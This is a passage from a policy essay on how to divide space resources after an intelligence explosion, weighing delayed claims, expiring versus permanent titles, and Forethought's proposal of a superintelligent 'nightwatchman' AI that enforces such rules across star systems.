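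MacAskill would also delay claims on space. Governments could agree to restrictions that begin only when AI progress becomes explosive, or when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. They could also add a clause to an ordinary space law today requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Few officials expect such travel soon, so few might object.

Work on the rules for claims can begin even if the claims themselves are delayed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property in space, so that governments don't have to design it in a hurry. *carving up the future* proposes agreeing now only on a minimum that hardly anyone would reject, such as preventing an immortal dictatorship, and otherwise concentrating on how people should make later decisions. A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman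 essay suggested increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking what went wrong before anyone settled other stars.

How an expiry date affects people born later depends on what happens after it passes. If a ban on claiming stars expires, the strongest country can begin seizing them, and its rivals may spend the years before then preparing for a race. If an owner's title expires, the star can return to a common fund. A settlement could therefore let titles lapse unless people renewed them, but keep the ban in force until people agreed to lift it.

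### The case for permanent rules

Permanent rules would let people plan, since few would pay for a voyage of 1,000 years if their title might lapse on the way. A permanent reserve would also be harder for people to divide among themselves than one that needed renewing, because each renewal would give those alive at the time a chance to do so. A reserve with a 90 percent chance of being renewed in a vote every 20 years would have a 35 percent chance of lasting 200 years and about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 1,000.

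Constitutions can provide some of this protection. Alaska's protects the principal of the state's oil fund. Germany's goes further and forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy. A settlement could similarly guarantee people born later a share, while letting each generation decide how to manage it. Protecting too much detail would be dangerous, because nobody could correct the drafters' mistakes, such as wrongly deciding that digital minds did not count.

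*Liberalism Forever* cites Karl Marx as a warning against discarding institutions during an upheaval. Marx saw downward pressure on wages and wealth concentrating in a few hands, and expected a crisis that would end capitalism. In the countries that industrialised first, property rights, free contracts and democracy survived, and wages are now far higher, inequality lower and political power more widely spread. But voters in those countries also changed the rules of ownership by introducing progressive income taxes and public pensions. Workers could also strike, but striking would not help people born after AGI.

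*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that people can fix mistakes between rounds if they divide space in stages, but cannot correct a single permanent grant. This is a strong objection to making the first division permanent, but a much weaker one to permanently guaranteeing later rounds.

### An enforcer in every star system

Forethought's nightwatchman is a superintelligent AI that could enforce a division even in distant galaxies, because every probe, including those leaving colonies, would have to carry a copy of it. It could protect a reserve from raiders for millions of years, but it would protect an owner's 82 shares just as reliably.

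Forethought calls the proposal "a lock-in event". If the code covered too much and was too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress. If it covered too little or was too easy to change, people could evade it or rewrite it for their own benefit. Forethought would therefore delay probes until people had thought carefully about the code.

Identical nightwatchmen could also share a fault that endangered every colony. Different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one would fail. If each of 1,000 independent designs had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was seriously flawed.

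Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen accept changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote by everyone, but does not settle who could vote. Limiting the vote to people who had approved the original settlement would permanently exclude those born later. If everyone could vote, people born later would have three quarters of the votes in the example once they had all grown up, though the rules would have to stop people from copying themselves to win.

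Distance would make voting much less useful. Forethought notes that historical empires held together despite communication delays of up to about three months. A message from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy would take around 2.5 million years, and the expansion of the universe would eventually make contact between some settlements impossible.

The original code could deal with this by including expiry terms. A nightwatchman could end a title a set period after the first settlers arrived, unless the people living around that star voted to renew it. It would not need a message from Earth, and the people affected by the title, nearly all of them born after the settlement, would make the decision.

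Forethought also suggests that nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once people had settled every star within reach and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That would limit how long a bad code could last, but it would also leave any share held for people not yet born unprotected. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point, in which case most people would depend on whatever rules their own galaxy had adopted by then.
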